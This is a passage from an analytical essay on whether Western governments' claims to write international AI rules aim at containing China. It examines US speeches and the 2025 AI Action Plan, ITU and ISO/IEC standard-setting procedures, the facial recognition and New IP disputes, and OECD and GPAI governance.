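Allied governments appealed to the same values but usually spoke more mildly about China. Raimondo had named the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, a new forum, as a place to work on AI. At its first meeting, in Pittsburgh in September 2021, the two sides promised AI that would respect human rights and democratic values. They criticised authoritarian governments for experimenting with social scoring but did not name China.

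In October 2021 Nadine Dorries, then Britain's digital secretary, gave the keynote speech at the Brookings Institution's Washington webinar *Aligning Technology Governance with Democratic Values*. The hosts chose the title, so it shows only that a British minister was comfortable speaking under it. Rishi Sunak more clearly claimed a leading role for Britain in a remark about joint British and American leadership in future technologies, which Chinese scholars quoted in 2023.

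By then American officials were talking more about risk. In July 2023 Blinken and Raimondo's *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* compared AI with the printing press and pointed to systems such as GPT-4. It called for countries to address the risks of AI together, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Secretaries Blinken and Raimondo Call for Multilateral Cooperation on Addressing AI* (2023). Blinken and Raimondo saw opportunities for this in the Trade and Technology Council, the coming British safety summit and the United Nations. China is a UN member and also attended the British summit.

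Blinken's emphasis changed with his audience. At the third Summit for Democracy, in South Korea, he spoke of "a profound stake" in keeping democracies at the front of AI innovation, as VOA's *Promoting Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* reported. At the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat, he spoke of shaping AI so that it remained a force for people "all around the world", according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*. A suspicious reader will notice the difference, but most diplomats adjust to their audience, and the two statements are compatible.

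On 24 October 2024 Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, which ordered American agencies, among other things, to test whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. In a speech that day, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) argued that a new policy was needed because the uncertainty about AI's future was unprecedented, and that the government had to prepare for the whole range of possibilities. He wanted the same policy to protect the American innovation that was "so critical to our advantage".

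### The AI Action Plan

The second Trump administration talked less about democracies and more about winning. On its website for the July 2025 *AI Action Plan*, the White House predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards" and reap economic and security benefits. The full document, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), uses "military" instead of "security".

The sentence is a forecast about power, not a claim of right or merit. If true, it would apply equally to a China with the largest ecosystem. It also matches the reasoning that Lu and colleagues attributed to Washington two years earlier, that a market lead produces rules which then protect the lead. In *America's AI Action Plan*, its summary of the plan's diplomatic goals, the White House concludes that America must spread its AI systems, hardware "and standards throughout the world". The main means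 is a programme to export complete packages of American AI.

One section, "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", begins by listing organisations that have proposed AI governance frameworks or strategies, including the United Nations, the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies), the G7, the G20 and the ITU. The White House complains that too many of them have called for burdensome regulation or written loosely worded codes of conduct, which it thinks spread cultural ideas at odds with American values. It also complains that Chinese companies have influenced some of this work because they want a say in standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

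Only the last complaint concerns China. China does not belong to the G7 or the OECD, so the administration's objections to them are more likely about regulation and culture. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* also reads the section this way, and finds the administration apparently more annoyed by regulation than by Chinese influence. Chinese critics who cite the section's title as proof of containment quote it accurately, but much of the text under it is about a dispute between Washington and its own allies.

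The meaning of "values" had also changed. In 2021 Blinken listed fighting disinformation among the tasks for democracies and praised the OECD's work on trustworthy AI. In 2025 the White House wanted to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk, and it put the OECD on its list of problem organisations. Both administrations may have believed what they said, since American parties disagree about values. But if American values can change this much in four years while the claim to write the rules stays the same, other countries have some reason to think the claim does not depend on those values.

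### Reasons on the record

The table sorts the main statements by the reason the speaker gave for the rules or policy. "Markets" covers exports, intellectual property and freedom from costly regulation, and "security" covers military strength and threats from other states.

| Statement | Which rules | Who should write them | Names China? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, October 2015 | Global trade | The United States | Yes | Markets, values |
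| Obama, May 2016 | Trade in the Asia-Pacific | The United States and its partners | Yes | Markets, values, security |
| Biden, February 2021 | Technology, including AI | The United States and Europe | Yes, earlier in the speech | Values |
| Biden in the Washington Post, June 2021 (Republic World) | Trade and technology | "Market democracies" | Yes | Security |
| Raimondo, July 2021 (Fromer and Xu Klein) | AI | The United States and its allies | Yes | Values, markets |
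| Sullivan, July 2021 | Technical standards and "rules of the road" | Democracies | Yes | Values, security |
| Blinken, July 2021 | Standards and norms for new technology | The United States and its partners | Yes | Values, markets, security |
| US–EU Trade and Technology Council, September 2021 | Trustworthy AI | The United States and the EU | No | Values |
| Blinken and Raimondo, July 2023 (Akin Gump) | Responses to AI risk | Many countries, in several forums | Not in Akin Gump's summary | AI risk in general |
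| Sullivan, October 2024 | US national security policy on AI | The US government | Not in his argument from uncertainty | Security |
| AI Action Plan, introduction, July 2025 (White House) | Global AI standards | The country with the largest AI ecosystem | No, only "competitors" | Markets, security |
| AI Action Plan, section on governance bodies, July 2025 (White House) | International AI governance | The United States and like-minded nations | Yes | Values, markets |

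Eight of the twelve statements give values as a reason, six give markets and six give security. None gives catastrophic risk as the reason why America or its allies, rather than China, should write the rules. The closest are Blinken's comparison with nuclear weapons, the 2023 article on AI risk and the speech on the 2024 memorandum. The first two present the danger as a reason for countries to act together.

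The Action Plan deals with catastrophic risk in other sections. The White House accepts that the most powerful models may soon create new dangers in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it tells a government testing centre to evaluate models for these dangers. It also wants laboratories with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. It hopes to get other countries to adopt such screening, so here it is trying to set international rules for the sake of safety. The Action Plan doesn't suggest that the screening would weaken China, and the United States would lose nothing if China adopted it too.

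The count of zero should be interpreted with some caution. Two of the statements are about trade, where nobody would expect a warning of catastrophe, and six more date from 2021, before ChatGPT made AI risk a subject for heads of government. Remarks about who should write the rules will also express more ambition than remarks about laboratory safety.

Even so, the record weakens claim 4 of the containment reading, that concern about catastrophe is a pretext. In their most quoted statements, these officials said openly that they wanted to write the rules and beat China, and most of them did not mention catastrophe. They may still have used safety as cover elsewhere, for example when defending export controls.

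### Habit, politics or a plan

The simplest explanation for these statements is that powerful countries normally want to write rules. Foreign Policy's *The World Might Want China's Rules* treats this as a large part of the rivalry, with each country promoting the norms it thinks the world order should rest on. If so, the same claim should appear outside AI and among America's rivals. Obama's trade campaign is an example from outside AI, and Xi Jinping's calls for more Chinese discourse power are an example from a rival.

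American analysts make much the same complaint as Lu and colleagues, with the countries reversed. Wong and Fedasiuk warn that the spread of Beijing's approach to AI regulation would lower barriers for Chinese exporters while raising costs and causing political trouble for American firms.

This account explains why Western governments openly want to write the rules (claim 1) without assuming any special hostility to China. It doesn't settle whether they want to do so at China's expense (claim 2), because great powers also have a long habit of holding each other back.

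Domestic politics is another possibility, because China is one of the few subjects that can win votes from both American parties. In his 2016 article, Obama openly urged Congress to pass the TPP. In *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Business, Government, and National Security Leaders* that September, Obama (2016) introduced a bipartisan group who had come to support the agreement. In July 2021, Sullivan urged Congress to pass a large bill on science and semiconductors in the same speech where he talked about rules of the road.

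The need for votes in Congress probably explains why officials made the argument so loudly and so often, but they seem to have believed it. Biden raised the contest with China even when he had nothing to pass, including in his online speech to the Munich conference, with reporters and in an interview with a newspaper columnist. The Brookings Institution's *Joe Biden worries that China might win* observes that he brought it up "all the time", not only in formal remarks. The Action Plan is further evidence, since it was limited to policies that the administration could deliver.

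Whether officials' statements are evidence of a plan to exclude China depends on what it would be excluded from. In 2021 the officials mostly wanted to outvote China inside organisations to which it belonged. Blinken, for example, was proud of having built a coalition against a proposal at the ITU. Countries ordinarily get their way in such bodies by building coalitions, and China is free to do the same. Sullivan went further by mentioning, alongside the public partnerships, "quieter initiatives" on export controls and investment screening, which he predicted would speed up. Those measures restrict what China can obtain rather than its participation in international organisations.

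In a 2025 plan, the White House offered American technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", sought to deny advanced computing power to adversaries, and threatened tariffs on allies that undercut American controls. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomes the plan's aim of countering China in governance bodies but finds that the plan treats partners largely as potential customers or obstacles. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the administration sees governance by an international body as an impediment and would rather set standards in practice by spreading American technology.

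This strongly supports claim 2 on chips and markets, but the plan is weaker on rule-writing than its title suggests. The section on Chinese influence recommends only that the State and Commerce Departments argue "vigorously" in international bodies for governance that promotes innovation, reflects American values and counters authoritarian influence. The White House did not propose removing Chinese delegates or companies from any of those bodies, or forbidding other governments to join one led by China. The draft letter of August 2026, which told 35 partners to choose between Washington and China's new organisation, went well beyond the plan.

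## The contest over AI standards in the ITU and ISO/IEC

Western and Chinese officials argue most about two bodies where countries agree on AI standards, and China votes in both. One is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. The other is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two federations of national standards bodies. The committee is called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42 for short.

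In 2021 Jake Sullivan wanted democracies to decide the outcomes in international standards bodies, and the Trump administration later complained in its AI Action Plan about the influence of Chinese companies there. How much either side can achieve depends on the bodies' voting rules, which make it hard to pass a standard against organised opposition but fairly easy to pass one when nobody is paying attention.

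### How the ITU approves a standard

The ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies, universities and civil society groups, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). Both kinds of member send delegates to the study groups that write the ITU's standards, which it calls "Recommendations".

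Work at the ITU begins with a "Question", its term for a topic of study. Under the ITU's rules of procedure (2024), a member state or another authorised member can propose one. Normally at least four members must promise practical help, such as written contributions, editors or a place to meet. The delegates present must agree by consensus that the topic is worth pursuing, and an advisory group checks that it does not duplicate other work. If the topic touches on policy or regulation, the ITU also consults all member states, and the topic goes ahead if 70% of those that reply approve or if none replies.

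Members can then propose standards under that Question, often attaching a first draft. The study group chooses editors, who may come from the proposing company, and other members send in written changes.

Once the text is mature, it follows one of two tracks. ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023) sets out the faster one. The study group gives its "consent", and the ITU puts the draft out for a four-week "last call". If nobody comments, except to correct typing errors, the draft becomes a Recommendation. Otherwise, experts try to resolve the comments, and the text goes out for three more weeks of comment or straight to a study group meeting. There, the study group looks for a version that no one opposes. Failing that, it can still approve the text unless two or more of the member states present oppose it. Companies can comment throughout,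 but only governments can block a text at this last stage.

The slower, traditional track is for texts with "policy or regulatory implications", or whose scope is in doubt. Governments get at least three months' notice of the approval meeting, and 70% of those that reply must agree to let it consider the text. A single government can then block the standard by opposing it at the meeting. A government with milder objections can abstain or have its reservations noted beneath the published text.

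Most draft ITU standards take the fast track, in which members who don't respond are counted as agreeing. At its April 2021 meeting, Study Group 16, which then handled multimedia, sent 24 drafts down the fast track and one down the traditional track, according to ITU (2021). The fast track favours members with enough staff to read the drafts.

### How ISO and IEC approve a standard

Each country's national standards body has one vote in SC 42. The American body, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private organisation, while China's is a government agency. Companies such as Huawei and Microsoft have no vote and take part by sending experts through these bodies.

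The ISO/IEC Directives set the procedure. A national body or the committee's secretariat can propose a standard. The participating countries vote on whether to start, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must name experts to do the work. Those experts write a draft, which the committee circulates for comment until it reaches consensus. The Directives define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on important points and do not require unanimity.

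National bodies then vote on the finished draft over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count.

| | ITU, fast track | ITU, traditional track | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can propose | Governments, companies and other members | The same | Mainly national standards bodies and committee secretariats |
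| Who drafts | Study group delegates | The same | Experts named by national bodies |
| Who has the final say | All members during the last call, then governments if a dispute remains | Governments | National bodies, with one vote each |
| What approval takes | No substantive comment in four weeks, or at most one government opposed at the meeting | 70% of government replies, then no government opposed | Two-thirds of participating members in favour and at most a quarter of all votes against |
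| What it takes to block | Two governments at the meeting | One government at the meeting | More than a third of participating members, or more than a quarter of all votes |

Either China or the United States can block a text alone on the ITU's traditional track, and with one partner on the fast track. Neither can block a text alone in SC 42, but each can usually find others to join it. A Western government that wanted to hold China back would find these bodies awkward to use, because China takes part in them and can object to any text aimed at it.

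### Why a voluntary standard can still bind

ITU and ISO/IEC standards are voluntary, but they gain force when someone with power over a market adopts them.

Standards affect markets most directly through purchasing. A city that wants street lights with cameras can require every bidder to meet an international standard, which gives a head start to any company whose product already complies. A source close to the ITU told the Financial Times that ZTE, a Chinese equipment maker, sold a smart street light that closely resembled the proposed standard for such lights, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*. Governments can also copy a standard into their own policy. Developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly do this with ITU standards, according to experts cited in the Financial Times' *Chinese tech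 groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*.

Trade law puts some pressure on countries to follow international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. If a country bases its rules for cameras on an international standard, the rules are presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a foreign manufacturer whose cameras do not comply has a weak complaint. If the country writes its own specification instead, exporters can ask it to justify the difference.

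The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international, so governments have another reason to care which body writes a standard. The United States has long argued that standards from industry-led bodies can qualify, while the ITU's strongest claim to being international is that almost every government belongs to it.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows certain European standards is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirements. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request and can draw on ISO/IEC texts. A definition agreed in SC 42 can therefore affect what a company has to show a European regulator.

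### China's part in the work

Chinese officials have held the top post in all three organisations. Zhao Houlin was secretary-general of the ITU from 2015 to 2022, Zhang Xiaogang was president of ISO from 2015 to 2017, and Shu Yinbiao was president of the IEC from 2020 to 2022. Companies such as ZTE, China Telecom and Dahua, a maker of surveillance cameras, have submitted drafts to the ITU.

A country's role in SC 42 is harder to measure by counting the posts it holds. ANSI took on the secretariat when ISO and IEC created the committee in 2017. The first meeting took place in Beijing in April 2018, and the chairman, Wael William Diab, then worked for Huawei. Observers could cite the secretariat as evidence of American control or the chairman's employer as evidence of Chinese control. The secretariat organises ballots and the chairman runs meetings, so both can influence the pace of work, but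 neither can supply the two-thirds of votes that a standard needs.

China also works at the ITU through the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), an intergovernmental group that prepares common regional proposals for ITU conferences. For the ITU's 2024 standards assembly, a Chinese delegate led the group's proposal to amend the rules of procedure, assisted by an Indian delegate, according to an APT list (2024). A Japanese delegate led the proposal on what each study group should cover. Indian and Japanese delegates drafted alongside China's even though both countries belong to the Quad, one of the "small circles" to which Lu Chuanying and his co-authors object.

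Chinese participants also hold working-level posts. At the April 2021 meeting of Study Group 16, a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences became associate rapporteur (deputy coordinator) of the group on AI in multimedia. The group also agreed to start nine new pieces of work.

None of this translates directly into influence. Study Group 16 started 39 new work items at that meeting and recorded another 16 from the months before it, so getting a topic onto the ITU's list is a modest achievement. A proposal still has to get through drafting and approval. The number of approved standards is therefore a better measure of influence than the number of proposals, which mostly reflects effort, but even an approved standard changes little if no buyer asks for it.

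The claim that Chinese influence in the ITU changes markets rests largely on the example of Africa. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, told the Financial Times that African governments usually follow the lead of China and the ITU because they cannot afford to write standards themselves. This is a plausible judgement from somebody who follows the subject, not a count of tenders or laws. African governments were also buying Chinese equipment for other reasons. Uganda, for example, bought a Huawei camera system with facial recognition while the ITU was still drafting its standard.

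Wingfield's remark resembles the complaint by Lu and his co-authors that developing countries can often only accept standards written by others. By "others" they meant the West, but in the ITU Chinese companies were writing some of the standards, and the countries that had to accept them were in much the same position.

In a 2018 report quoted by Biometric Update, the US think tank New America traced China's participation to a long-standing concern that Chinese representatives had not helped write the rules of the global internet. The government did not want this to happen again with AI. American officials gave a very similar reason for their own efforts.

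### The facial recognition draft

In September 2017 China Telecom proposed that the ITU write requirements for face recognition systems and supplied an initial text. The proposal appears in the document register as ITU's *New* (2017). That November, Study Group 16 registered a draft standard on face recognition in video surveillance under the working name F.FRAVSReqs.

The draft became controversial in December 2019, when the Financial Times reported on leaked ITU documents showing that Chinese companies were proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. According to Biometric Update's account of the report, the facial recognition draft included a requirement to store people's race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars in a database. Critics said the Chinese proposals went beyond technical specifications into policy. Mehwish Ansari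 of Article 19, a human rights group, said ITU standards meetings had almost no experts on human rights, consumer protection or data protection.

The drafters expected to finish the face recognition requirements by the end of 2019 and then use the fast track. Instead, the draft moved to the traditional track in March 2020, according to the work programme entry, ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). Canada and the United States submitted a joint paper that June with a "proposed way forward" (ITU, *F.FRAVSReqs*, 2020).

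In April 2021, 19 European states and the EU proposed abandoning the work, according to ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021). Britain proposed the same in a separate paper. The study group agreed to stop later that month, about three and a half years after China Telecom's proposal.

Publicity and organised opposition probably mattered more than the change of track, even though the change gave every government a veto. By the end, 20 governments wanted to drop the draft, and under the fast-track rules two would have been enough to block it at a meeting. The fast track depends on nobody objecting, which was no longer likely after the leak.

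Antony Blinken was probably thinking of this draft three months later, when he credited the United States with organising the opposition to facial recognition norms at the ITU. The documents partly support his claim, since Washington co-signed a paper, but the proposals to end the work came from Europe and Britain. American diplomats may have done a lot in private.

The ITU restricts the papers to members, so the public can see who objected but not why. There was no general Western objection to international standards for this use of the technology, since ISO and IEC had published one in 2019. It covers face recognition in video surveillance, including where to place cameras and how to compile a watchlist, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems*. Chinese observers could fairly ask why such a standard was acceptable from one body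 and not from another. The reported requirement to record race and skin colour is a good answer, and the nationality of the drafters may have been another.

The progress of related proposals suggests that Western attention was limited. At the same April 2021 meeting, the study group sent three texts on cameras and video surveillance to the fast track. It also agreed to start work on a standard for training algorithms in surveillance systems, which Dahua had proposed the month before, according to ITU's *New* (2021). In December 2022 the ITU completed a standard with a closely matching title, *Requirements and architecture of an algorithm-training system for intelligent video surveillance* (2022). A draft on recognising vehicles in surveillance footage, also on the fast track, was still under study in the ITU's 2025–2028 work period.

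A campaign to keep Chinese surveillance companies out of the ITU, or a thorough campaign for human rights, should have opposed Dahua's proposal too. The governments involved seem to have stopped only the one draft that had become notorious. This counts against the idea of a systematic plan to contain China through standards, and it also suggests that Western governments were not very vigilant.

### New IP

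Huawei presented a second disputed proposal, "New IP", at the ITU in 2019, with support from Chinese telecommunications operators and the industry ministry. IP, the internet protocol, is the set of rules computers use to address and send packets of data to one another. Huawei argued that the existing protocol would not cope with future uses that need very short delays, such as holographic calls, or with a growing variety of networks. It wanted the ITU to start designing a successor.

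Critics worried about both New IP's design and its venue, the ITU. Most internet protocols come from the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers take part as individuals and American companies are influential. Moving the work to the ITU would have given governments a much larger say. *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), by the American technology think tank ITIF, describes New IP as a plan for a centralised internet under state direction. Huawei denied that it was building political control into the design. The ITU did not adopt New IP as a standard.

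Unlike the dispute over facial recognition, this one was about who governs a network that everybody uses. The existing arrangement suited American companies, and the proposed one would have suited Huawei and governments that want more control over what passes through their networks. American companies' commercial interest does not make the fear about state control unreasonable.

ITIF treats facial recognition and New IP as the main problem cases at the ITU. It adds that hundreds of standards bodies and tens of thousands of standards work without trouble, partly because of legally binding commitments that most countries made in 1995. ITIF is critical of Beijing's technology policy, so its view that the problem is mainly confined to the ITU carries some weight. Much of the political rhetoric about standards describes a wider contest than ITIF found.

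### The European and American strategies

The European Commission published a standardisation strategy in February 2022 and argued in it that Europe's competitiveness, technological sovereignty and values depended on its success in setting international standards. Most of the strategy's measures were about coordination, such as a forum to agree priorities and a senior official to oversee standards work across the Commission.

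One measure did restrict foreign companies. Large companies from outside Europe could vote in the main European telecommunications standards body, including on standards that carry legal weight because they show how to comply with EU law. The Commission proposed that only the national standards bodies of EU and European Economic Area countries should take the key decisions on standards it had requested. The EU passed this into law the same year.

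Europe's rule change is the clearest case of exclusion in this field, and Chinese companies had reason to dislike it. But it covered only European standards written in support of European law, and China reserves comparable decisions about its own national standards to Chinese institutions. The change is good evidence that Europe wants to write its own rules. Because it also took votes away from companies based in the United States, Europe's main ally, on equal terms, it is poor evidence of a joint Western plan against China.

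The White House followed in May 2023 with a national standards strategy for critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It accused strategic competitors of using standards to advance military-industrial policies and autocratic aims, and of biasing a process that ought to be neutral. It proposed more research funding, more training for standards experts, help for smaller organisations to take part, and closer work with allies. It kept the American practice of letting private companies lead.

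Like the speeches of 2021, Washington's strategy aimed to win more arguments inside organisations that China also belongs to. China's own standards strategy, published that year, includes several of the same measures. Washington would not be pleased if China carried them out better. Its strategy is therefore meant to compete with China rather than to reduce risk, but it does not try to reduce China's capabilities.

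An earlier US move to contain Huawei led some American firms to hold back in standards work. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies named. American firms became unsure whether they could legally discuss technical details in standards meetings that Huawei attended, and the reticence of some left Huawei freer to shape the results. In June 2020 the department issued a rule that allowed American firms to share certain technology with Huawei to develop standards.

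The department made the exception to bring American companies back into standards discussions, not to help Huawei. Even so, Washington relaxed the restriction on Huawei when it began to reduce American influence over standards. This is a small piece of evidence against claim 2, that the rules are meant to come at China's expense, but only for standards bodies. It provides no similar evidence about chips.

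### The fight for ITU posts

Zhao won a second term as secretary-general unopposed in 2018. American critics worried that a Chinese official at the head of the ITU would favour Chinese companies. In April 2019, as Reuters reported, he said that politics, not evidence, drove the accusations against Huawei's equipment. The remark was useful to Huawei because Washington was then pressing its allies to keep the company out of their 5G networks.

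The secretary-general has less power over standards than this dispute might suggest. Study groups write and approve them, and the secretary-general publishes the result. The director of the standardisation bureau is more involved, since he announces last calls and runs the consultations with governments, but neither official votes on the texts. The secretary-general mainly gains a public platform and influence over the organisation's priorities and staff.

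In 2022 Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American and longtime ITU official, defeated Rashid Ismailov of Russia by 139 votes to 25 to become the ITU's secretary-general. Supporters of both candidates described the election as a choice about the future of the internet. It took place seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which accounted for some of her majority, so the result is an imperfect measure of support for American views on technology.

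Bogdan-Martin won a second term on 12 November 2026 at the ITU's conference in Doha, with 164 of the 173 votes cast. Reuters described her re-election as a key aim of an administration trying to counter China. But she ran unopposed, and at most nine voters withheld their support, so many of China's close partners must have voted for her. Zhao's unopposed re-election in 2018 is no better evidence of Chinese dominance, since incumbents who have made few enemies tend to be re-elected.

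The effort Washington put into the post seems inconsistent with the Action Plan's complaints about a group of bodies that included the ITU. The administration may have wanted an American in charge because it distrusted the organisation. Another possible explanation, which has little to do with AI, is that the ITU also manages the world's radio frequencies and satellite orbits, on which American companies and armed forces depend.

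The Doha conference also re-elected Seizo Onoe of Japan as director of the standardisation bureau, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). None of the five top elected officials is Chinese, so if the United States aimed to keep Chinese officials out of the top jobs, it succeeded. But China kept all its rights in the study groups and its place in the governing bodies. Like the United States, it won a seat on the 48-member council that governs the ITU between conferences and has a national on the 12-member board that oversees the radio rules.

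### What Doha decided on AI

The 179 member states at the Doha conference also set the ITU's priorities for the next four years. They agreed to promote secure and interoperable use of AI, so that systems from different makers work together. They also agreed to support international AI standards and best practices that make communications networks more efficient and resilient, and to help developing countries build the necessary skills, according to IT-Online.

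These cautious decisions confirm that the ITU will keep writing AI standards, which suits China. They also tie those standards to communications, which suits governments that do not want the ITU to become a general AI regulator. The decisions passed by consensus, so neither Washington nor Beijing considered them worth opposing publicly. IT-Online's list of priorities does not address dangerous capabilities in advanced models or loss of human control.

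### Whether any disputed standard concerns catastrophic risk

The best-known disputes in the ITU concern surveillance and control of the network. The first group covers facial recognition, vehicle recognition and the training of surveillance algorithms, which also matter commercially to companies such as Dahua. The second concerns New IP, which would also have helped particular suppliers. Western governments and their supporters objected publicly on grounds of human rights, state control and fair competition. They did not need to invoke catastrophic risk, which was not at issue in any of these disputes.

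Standards work in the ITU and ISO/IEC therefore offers almost no support for claim 4 of the containment reading, that concern about catastrophe is a pretext. A Chinese critic could similarly argue that concern about human rights is a pretext. The facial recognition case gives that argument some support, because the objections were so selective, but it also produced a specific reason for alarm that did not depend on who wrote the draft.

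Nobody disputes much of the ITU's AI work. In March 2026 its secretary-general reported more than 470 AI standards and related publications, published or in development. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) covers subjects such as managing networks, compressing images, measuring the environmental impact of AI systems and running smart cities. The standards that come closest to addressing catastrophic risk concern the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. They cover threats to agents, frameworks for trusting them and ways of establishing an agent's identity.

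Such standards could help investigators of a serious incident, such as an agent's attack on a foreign network, identify the agent and who was running it. But identifying an agent does not make it obey its operators, and a standard on identity would be useful even to someone who dismissed fears about loss of control.

The best-known ISO/IEC texts are similarly general. One, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should set up a management system for AI, with policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. The same standard could be applied to a model that might help somebody build a biological weapon or to a furniture shop's chatbot. It does not specify how to test a model for dangerous capabilities or what result should stop a release.

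Standards bodies work best when engineers already know how to do something and need to agree on a common way to do it, but methods for testing whether a model might escape human control are still changing. ITU standards also typically take about two years to draft and adopt, according to Biometric Update, and AI companies may release several generations of models in that time.

Chinese participants have used the language of safety at the ITU as well. One Asia-Pacific proposal, APT's *New Res (AI)*, called for work on standards to ensure AI "safety and trustworthiness" in telecommunications. The lead contact was Yuan Zhang of China Telecom, whose name also appears as an editor of the abandoned facial recognition draft. The other contacts came from India, Malaysia and Iran.

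The proposal shows that China wants a part in writing standards for AI safety. Its title is about telecommunications and does not suggest that its sponsors had catastrophe in mind. Telecommunications companies have ordinary reasons to want AI in their networks to be reliable. The proposal is weak evidence that a Chinese company, having failed to get its surveillance standard through, was now trying to gain influence in the name of safety. Lu and his co-authors inferred a hidden motive on equally weak grounds when they wrote about Rishi Sunak.

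## AI governance groups limited to democracies

Besides working in the ITU and SC 42, Western governments have written AI rules in smaller groups where China has no seat. The main ones are the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Summit for Democracy, the G7 and the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU. Lu Chuanying and his co-authors complained of "small circles" like these. The members usually present themselves as democracies, although some groups now include undemocratic governments.

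### How a small group sets rules for others

The members agree on a text among themselves, then put it into their own laws, purchasing conditions, aid programmes and trade agreements, which gives outsiders a practical reason to follow it. They also invite other countries to sign the text as it stands.

In 2023 OECD countries revised their definition of an "AI system" to mean, roughly, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. According to Hoxtell's study of the Council of Europe's AI treaty negotiations, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), the companies taking part argued for a definition in line with the OECD's. The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) and the EU's AI Act both adopted almost the same wording. A Chinese company that sells software in Europe must now work out whether its product fits a definition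 that Beijing had no part in writing. However, the definition does not favour American products over Chinese ones.

Aid is a gentler way to spread AI rules. The OECD has been preparing a toolkit to help developing countries turn its AI principles into policy. Costa Rica started the project because many of these countries lacked the means to apply the principles, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI*. Regional workshops give them a say in how they apply the principles, which were written before the project began.

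### The OECD principles and the G20

In May 2019 the OECD's 36 members and six other countries, including Brazil and Argentina, adopted the OECD AI Principles. More than 50 experts from governments, business, universities, trade unions and other groups had guided the drafting, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The principles call for AI that is robust, safe, fair and respectful of human rights and democratic values. They are not legally binding, but JD Supra's *AI Watch* notes that OECD recommendations carry a political commitment and an expectation that governments will try to implement them.

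China does not belong to the OECD and had no vote on the text, but it accepted most of the content a month later. At Osaka in June 2019, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, endorsed AI principles based on the OECD's, according to a report by the OECD (2024). The G20 version kept the passage on respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Beijing calls its own political system democratic, so it could agree to these words without accepting what Western governments meant by them.

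China could also ask to adhere to the original OECD recommendation, which contains the principles and invites non-members to "take due account of, and adhere to" it. Eight non-members had done so by December 2023, including Egypt and Singapore, and Hoxtell counted ten in 2025. China has not, apparently by choice. It already had the G20 version, and adhering would have added to the standing of an organisation it doesn't belong to.

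The principles have little to do with catastrophic risk. A May 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that threatens undue harm. That would matter if someone lost control of an advanced model, but the principles include no test for dangerous capabilities.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France spent nearly two years trying to launch an international panel on responsible AI. The first Trump administration was the only G7 government that refused to join, because it feared that too much attention to regulation would slow American innovation. Cédric O, France's digital minister, warned Washington that its refusal would help China, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China’s influence* (2020).

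The Trump administration ended its boycott of the G7's AI partnership in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties (*US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*). He also complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape facial recognition standards at the United Nations. He told Bloomberg that the partnership was an "important" check on China's approach to AI, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership*. FedScoop reported that he compared it in a newspaper article to the Prague Proposals on 5G security and the Blue Dot Network for infrastructure. Many people saw those projects as answers to Huawei and China's Belt and Road programme.

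These statements give Chinese critics clear evidence of motive. But Kratsios also told the Associated Press that American negotiators had worked hard to make clear that the partnership "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". Washington joined the group to counter China, but first made sure that the group could not make rules, because it did not want rules for American companies. The episode therefore supports claim 2 of the containment reading, that the West wants to write the rules at China's expense, as a matter of intention, but it does not support claim 3, that the rules would hold China back.

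The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence began in June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU. They committed to "shared democratic values" as set out in the OECD recommendation (UK government, *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Singapore, which the same party has governed since independence, was one of the founders. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's AI work, bringing it to 44 countries (OECD, 2024). New members must now adhere to the OECD recommendation, show that they actively promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights" and pay €20,000 a year, among other conditions (OECD, *About our work, partnerships and governance*).

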